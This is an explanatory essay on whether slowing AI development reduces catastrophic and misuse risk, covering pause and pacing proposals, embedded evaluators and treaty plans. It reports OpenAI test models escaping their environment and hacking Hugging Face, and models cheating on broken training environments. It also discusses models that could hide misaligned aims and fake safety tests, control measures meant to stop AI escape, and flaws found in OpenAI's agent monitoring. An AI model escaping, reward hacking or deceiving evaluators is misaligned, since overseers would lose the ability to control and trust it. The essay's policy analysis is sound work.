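# Does slowing AI progress reduce catastrophic and misuse risk, and how do governments judge that risk?

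## What slowing AI progress means and how it became a live question

Slowing AI progress means deliberately reducing the speed at which artificial intelligence systems gain new abilities. Supporters want to give researchers more time to learn how to control the systems, and everyone else more time to prepare for criminals or hostile states using them. Opponents argue that a slowdown gives up benefits and lets rivals take the lead, perhaps without removing much danger. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported a slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments had to respond. A government needs to know roughly how large the risk is before it can sensibly order, check or lift a slowdown.

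Slowing AI progress means slowing capability progress, the growth in what AI systems can do. This growth is separate from how many people use the systems and how safe they are. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software and write a program to exploit it has a capability its predecessor lacked, however many people use it and even if it refuses to help thieves. Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given time, including any that a company has built but not released.

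### Pause, pacing and other kinds of delay

"Slowdown" means any deliberate reduction in the speed of capability progress, but people confuse it with narrower terms. In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development" among the leading laboratories. The news site Semafor reported this as a call for a possible "mandated pause". A slowdown and a pause are different policies, and the stages of a model's life help explain why.

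A developer first pretrains a model on vast quantities of data, then trains it further, partly to make it useful and partly to align it, that is, to make it pursue what its developers intend. The developer then tests the model, often uses it inside the company (including to work on the code for the next model), and eventually releases it. Customers may take years to build it into their own work. A delay at one stage may not slow the others.

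A pause is a temporary halt to improving frontier capabilities. The standard example is the one proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent audits. Work on making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand would continue, so the proposed pause was much narrower than a halt to all AI research.

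A pause can also end on a condition instead of a date. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such systems safely and strong public support for building them, so it could last two years or indefinitely.

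Pacing is a slowdown in which development continues, but at a rate that its supporters hope will let safety work keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to mean that companies keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) thinks the choice of "pacing" over older words such as "pause" and "shutdown" helped win signatures for a July 2026 statement by AI company staff.

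Pacing AI development can turn into a pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants regulators to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. If a regulator enforced that rule and the safety research failed, development beyond the threshold would stop for an unknown length of time.

A cap on compute limits the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. The 2023 letter quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". A cap is attractive because inspectors can count chips and power stations. But a developer with a better training method gets a more capable model out of the same chips, so capability can keep rising under a fixed cap. Amodei prefers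 thresholds on capability itself, which avoid that problem but require somebody to measure capability well.

Delaying a release happens after a model has been built, but it is easy to mistake for a slowdown in development. The Taiwanese journalist 莊 (2026), in *DeepMind CEO示警*, reported that OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 models back from the public for about two weeks in mid-2026 because the Trump administration first wanted a security review of their hacking abilities. Such a delay limits who has the model, but unless another rule forbids it, the developer can use the model during those two weeks to build the next one.

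Anthropic has tried both sorts of delay. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger notes that the company held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and later moved the start of pretraining for a new model from November to January. Only the second postpones the training of a more capable model directly. (The first may do so indirectly, by costing the company revenue that would have paid for more research.)

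Society can also adopt AI more slowly, as when hospitals, banks or armies wait before letting AI systems act for them. This doesn't slow capability progress, so it is not a slowdown in the sense above, but it can still prevent harm. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Oleksandr Yaremchuk of the security firm Manifold Security argues that companies already struggle to control AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, once they have given them real passwords and access. He says slowing the next generation won't fix that. His point seems right, but careful customers don't protect against an accident inside a laboratory or a criminal who won't take the same care.

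### Loss of control and misuse

The catastrophes at issue are of two kinds. Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' intentions in a way people cannot reverse. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons.

Milder incidents related to both risks occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped their lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked an internal system at Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Nobody had asked the models to do this, but people regained control, so it was not a full loss of control. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked people's attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance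 and research that could have led to biological weapons (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*).

Misuse and loss of control also have different remedies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

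A slowdown may therefore affect the two risks differently. The danger of losing control is greatest with the newest and most capable models, and it can arise before they are released. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during testing. Delaying their release would not have prevented this, but delaying their training would at least have given the engineers more time to secure the environment.

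To misuse a model, a person needs access to it through a commercial product, a stolen copy or an open-weight release, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Delaying a release can help a lot, since software companies can repair flaws before attackers get the tool that finds them. A pause in training postpones the next dangerous capability but does not remove models already in circulation. People who worry mainly about misuse and people who worry mainly about loss of control could therefore reasonably disagree about what a six-month pause would achieve.

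### Danger per month and danger per step

Arguments about delay also need a way to express danger over time. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. A rate of 0.01, or one in a hundred, serves here as an illustration and not an estimate of the real risk. At that rate, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent, slightly below 12 because each month's risk only counts if the earlier months passed safely. Over two years at the same rate, the chance is about 21 percent.

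The hazard rate need not stay constant, and whether waiting is wise depends heavily on what changes it. State hazard is danger that builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. If anyone can download a model that helps break into hospital networks, each additional month adds some chance of a terrible attack. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a new level, however fast or slow the advance. Training a far more capable model for the first time might carry this kind of danger, because the model could turn out to have aims its developers can't control.

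If the next generation of models carries a step hazard of 5 percent, developers who get there in three years instead of one still face 5 percent, unless somebody uses the two extra years to reduce it. With state hazard, two extra years at the present level mean two more years of the present monthly risk, but they also delay the next level, where the monthly risk may be higher.

Misuse of widely available models looks mostly like a state hazard, and loss of control over a new model looks mostly like a step hazard. The match is rough, because a company that runs thousands of agents it only partly understands takes some risk of losing control every day it runs them, even without a new advance.

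### From an open letter to a government question

Amodei himself thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. The main events are listed below.

- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause of at least six months, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.
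- On 9 July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommended a course on which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
- On 14 July Hassabis called for US oversight of frontier models, with reviews up to 30 days before release.
- On 28 July, by the count in Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on the tools for a slowdown, though not yet a slowdown itself.
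- On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him, as AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) records.
- In the days that followed President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way.
- A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered the American calls with a complaint about "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".
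- On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments.
- On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, in which he proposed federal legislation and announced that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

According to TechRadar, Trump's main objection was that China would catch up. This objection applies if the US slows down alone, and would be much weaker if China slowed down too. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, which suggests he thought the fears were overblown. Guo's complaint was about American motives and manners, and outsiders can learn very little from it about how dangerous the Chinese government believes frontier AI to be.

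Whether a slowdown would reduce risk depends partly on what researchers learn during the delay. Their work would have to lower step hazard (the risk from the transition to more advanced AI) by more than the extra months add in state hazard (the risk that builds up while the world waits). The slowdown would also have to hold, and rivals, secret projects and better training methods could cancel out the delay that careful companies accept. It is unclear how much a slowdown would reduce misuse, because much of it may come from models that people already have.

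Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify a slowdown. The Tech Trenches blogger points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger accepts that the schedule probably changed, because the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. To know whether every frontier company had slowed down, at home and abroad, a government would need far better evidence.

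## The case for slowing development so that safety work can keep up

People who want to slow AI development expect great benefits from the technology and think developers can build it safely, but not at the present speed. They argue that models now improve faster than researchers learn to control them, and that a modest delay would let researchers catch up. Most of the detailed proposals come from the heads of AI companies, above all from Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial interest in these proposals because they sell the models and would profit from any rule that burdened their rivals more than themselves.

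### What the extra time would be for

In his September essay, Amodei writes that he saw little sense in pausing in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive people or hack computers. Studying alignment on them was, he writes, like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models sometimes cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can look for the cause and test a fix. His argument depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the later hazard. If it was close to zero in 2023 and is high now, opposing a pause then is consistent with supporting a slowdown now.

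Two developments in 2026 changed his mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though this is one well-placed person's guess.

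Amodei doesn't treat the break-in as OpenAI's failure alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes him admitting that milder incidents at Anthropic came partly from poor filtering of broken training environments. A training environment is a practice task on which a model earns a reward. If the task is faulty, the model may earn the reward by cheating, and training then strengthens the habit. Engineers with more time could plausibly find more of these faults, so slower development might reduce this problem. Other gaps look much harder to close quickly. For example, Amodei writes that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

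He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels, and believes that alignment research in that time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
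2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators are meant to make a promise to slow down believable. Coordination among democracies would keep a careful company from losing ground to careless rivals in those countries, and global coordination would keep a careful country from losing ground to careless ones. At the global level, Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and describes it as barely achievable.

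In September, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae objected that this lets others observe the company's work but doesn't slow it, because any actual slowdown had always depended on someone else's consent.

### Preparing to slow down

In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mechanism would be loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic's conditions were that the leading laboratories take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

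The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They think society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier. Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they don't say what the tools should be.

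The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI as well as Amodei, and their reasons differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort can work only if it is international, and warns that a bad implementation could make things worse. Ethan Perez of Anthropic says safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and he expects them to meet problems that need more time. The 1,386 signatures therefore show that many people close to the work want the option of slowing down, but not that every signatory wants to slow down now.

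Hassabis proposes an institution that could exercise such an option. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI equivalent would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Smaller companies and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

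In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he published the plan because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot". A 30-day review would help with hacking but, like any delay to a release, would do less about loss of control. The important part of the plan for loss of control is the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis would add if the situation became serious enough.

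In thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants much stronger restrictions, complains that Hassabis's proposal has no plan for what to do once the body finds a dangerous model. That is slightly unfair, since the reviewers could refuse a release and the body could coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger the slowdown or how it would end. Amodei wanted firmer powers. In June he proposed a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

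### The November proposals

By November Amodei had turned his three steps into an outline for American legislation. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarises the first two of the outline's five principles in detail.

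1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.
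3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have employee-like access at every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The outline covers activity inside the company, which a review before release would catch too late. It also relies on somebody being able to tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. thezvi supports the requirement but doubts that a law could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another as its main policy.

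The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. It also reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, people would study the new model before it helped with the next.

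If a company needs *T* days to get from one model to the next and the law adds a wait of *W* days, each cycle takes 1 + *W*/*T* times as long as it would without the wait. If *T* is 180 and *W* is 90, the cycle takes one and a half times as long. If automation later cuts *T* to 10 days, the same 90-day wait makes the cycle ten times as long. A fixed wait is therefore a mild restriction at today's speeds but a severe one in a runaway, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

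The formula probably overstates the effect. A company could use its older models to keep working on the successor during the wait, and it could respond to the rule by making each new model a bigger advance on the last.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. By the same formula, this pause would lengthen a 180-day cycle by about 8 percent.

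Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters against theft. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. He calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, the delay gives up about 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. Six weeks is also little more than a tenth of the shortest delay he hoped for in September.

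### How embedded evaluation has worked

A slowdown that depends on company promises needs evaluators inside the companies to check that those promises are kept. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose. OpenAI ran a summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then in November signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

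The terms vary considerably. Those below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and from Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Access | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
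| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people with office space, company computers and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR may publicly dispute a redaction | METR, without an Anthropic veto |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic, through its right of approval | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves |
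| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher each for three weeks, accompanied on site, with code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | The evaluators, but only a broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI, for confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo, in two reports; it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to use what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |

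METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to what Amodei promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may share information with the team much as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The ban on architecture information could still matter, because a company's trade secrets can also be relevant to how risky a model is. The access has produced information that outsiders could not easily have got. METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

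In OpenAI's pilot, independent evaluators found several weaknesses in the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public had to take the company's word for them.

The November agreements are more open but fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to Slack, where employees talk to each other. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx thinks free conversation matters because employees can point out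 what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo is looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developers, METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful, but none of the four assignments is to check how fast OpenAI is moving. The AI companies also choose their own evaluators. A government that wanted proof of a slowdown would need to assign that task explicitly, and would probably want a say in choosing the evaluators.

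### Who gains from restraint

Many critics think the call for pacing serves the companies that make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was leading its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei conceded much of this in November, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

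Regulation can also protect dominant companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs a large company and a small one similar amounts, so it burdens the small one more. The column notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the September plan a bid to form a cartel and disputed METR's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gives grounds for the second charge. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine it receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

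How much the leader gains depends on the kind of slowdown. If regulators held every company to the same rate of progress, today's ranking would tend to stay the same, and Anthropic would benefit. If they blocked models above a capability threshold, the leader would hit the limit first while its rivals caught up. Amodei's fifth principle is the second kind of slowdown, which counts somewhat against the cartel theory. The cost of audits is still a fair worry, though a smaller one if the rules exempt everyone below the frontier, as Hassabis proposes.

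Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up money for safety. In the exchange covered in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he cites the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China, among other decisions. In his November essay, he also opposes letting federal law broadly displace stricter state laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and the company had dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

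The timing also gives reason for suspicion. Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and the second 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches observes that the October prospectus presented the training delay as a business risk, while the November essay presented it as leadership on safety. The company also kept releasing new models, on 22 September and 9 November. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A sales motive could explain when Anthropic spoke, but it doesn't explain well why senior scientists at Google, Meta and OpenAI signed, since they had no obvious reason to help a competitor sell shares.

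The 14-day rule is as hard for outsiders to check as the postponed training run. The Tech Trenches blogger points out that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. METR's staff are well placed to examine both, since they can see internal systems and talk to employees. A public statement from METR on the dates and how Anthropic applied the exemption would be much stronger evidence than another essay by Amodei.

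Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade, and a promise among AI companies to develop more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection, and advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek a new exemption from Congress. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei had already asked for a waiver.

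Legislation would largely avoid the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. Amodei prefers regulation anyway, since it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Without regulation, a company that slows down has to do so alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the same autumn that Anthropic postponed its training run.

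## The case for delaying superintelligence by years or stopping

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, wants about a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and MIRI both fear that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would take control permanently, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

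Even people who worried about AI used to quickly dismiss the idea of slowing it down. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that the usual answer was "of course not", after which people avoided the subject. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be a firm "probably".

### Why months may not be enough

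After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could look for the fault, fix it and carry on. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains why he doesn't trust this approach. It works for mistakes that people notice quickly, which is how engineers normally learn. But a model that understands its own situation might realise that its aims differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to. The developers might then discover the worst mistake only when it was too late.

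He also expects delays to add up. Developers may change methods several times between today's models and superintelligence, with many training runs for each method, and they may need to stop and start again more than once. Safer methods may also be slower, for instance if they need more compute and so a longer training run.

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade on their own. He is more hopeful if they first get trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, since a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed might solve the rest in a few years.

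The argument about hidden failures is a good reason not to rely on patching. It also complicates the case for a long delay, because ten years of reassuring tests wouldn't prove much if a model could fake the results. Researchers would have to use the time to find better evidence than behaviour in tests.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, makes a more general argument for what he calls capability restraint. He argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity. AIs may do most of that work, and he thinks they should, because human alignment researchers are few and slow, but the AIs would still need time. Automation also speeds up capability research, so without restraint the stages would get shorter as the work got harder.

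He thinks rivals may have more reason to hold back than people assume. In his illustration, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10 percent. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, since 50 percent is better than 60. But if it expects the rival to wait, racing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to cooperate. The numbers are invented. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would also race anyway.

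### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses a year-by-year story to recommend a course of action called Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, goes through the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

1. In the late 2020s, after more scares like the one over Mythos, the American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race.
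2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace almost all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.
3. Existing companies keep training and selling models, but under a ceiling on capability. From the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment and on most of the world's other problems.
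5. Around 2040, if people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Humans still run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

During the pause, safety would rest mainly on control, meaning the AIs couldn't escape or do serious damage even if they tried. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. The authors don't think these measures would contain a superintelligence, so their plan stops short of building one.

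Research would be almost completely open. Outsiders could see the same training code, model designs and results as a company's own researchers, and could run the same experiments. The models' parameters and customers' conversations would stay secret. If either government disliked something a company was doing, the two governments could discuss it and perhaps ban it.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR researcher for Planned Obsolescence, explains the appeal of open AI research. For a recent report on risks at AI companies, METR had to work out its argument beforehand and show how each question was relevant to misalignment. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. If research were open, outsiders could follow up on things they hadn't thought to ask about, and competitors could report a company that broke the rules.

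The same researcher admits that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead. It would also discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since rivals could copy them immediately. The plan treats this discouragement as a benefit, because the aim is for progress to come mostly from additional compute, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the plan, a commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, accepts that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter worries that published methods could make open-weight models already in circulation more dangerous, which seems a serious drawback for anyone concerned about misuse.

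More compute would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because countries would return to the race with far more chips than they had when they left it. The plan therefore lets each side destroy data centres built since the deal began.

### Why 2040, and why growth stays fast

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Its authors doubt the deal would last, so they don't delay superintelligence for 50 years. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, and that the START treaties lasted decades but eventually lapsed. A secret project with a small stock of hidden chips might also catch up after a decade or more, and better technology could let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university hardware. He adds that the world would meanwhile remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might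 help prevent.

The economy would grow very fast because the ceiling limits how capable each AI is but not how many people can use. An AI as good as a top expert would be cheaper and faster than a person, and the number of such workers could double once or twice a year. In this scenario, the economy grows about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, after which governments limit growth to one doubling a year. (At 3 percent growth, doubling takes about 23 years.) By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the government supports people with a dividend from the AI economy.

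thezvi, who is sympathetic to the plan, calls these figures overly optimistic in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but thinks slower growth wouldn't change the recommendation much. That seems right for safety. Slower growth would matter more for the politics, because the plan relies on the dividend to keep people supporting the deal.

### Four ways to pace a company

The United States could also start with domestic measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the staff letter of July 2026, sets out four methods.

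| Method | What a company would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by spending all its compute on outside customers | It could prepare training data for later, and people could still make existing models more efficient |
| Minimum shares of compute | Spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety work |
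| Nine-month lag | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research | Auditors must be able to tell which work counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Keep existential risk below a limit, for example 1 percent a month | Assessors must be accurate and able to resist pressure |

The project would start with the pause as a stopgap, then replace it with either the compute shares or the lag, and move to a cap on risk when assessors were ready. It would begin in earnest roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively now, but all want to try moderate versions.

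The compute shares would leave 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish their safety work because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capability research. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then be paying for results it had to share with its competitors.

The lag resembles Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days but is at least three times as long. Both would matter most in a runaway, so people who doubt one will happen could accept the lag and lose little. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

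A cap on existential risk, the chance of extinction or of people permanently losing control of their future, would limit the danger directly. A company could advance when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a strong reason to withdraw a misbehaving model. The project offers a cap of 1 percent a month only as an example, and thinks companies might struggle to meet even that, but 1 percent a month is a lot. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of getting through a month safely would be 0.99 cubed, or about 97 percent. Over 17 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40 percent. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

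### Halting development by treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe AI. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risk of extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors, rather than easing on a fixed timetable.

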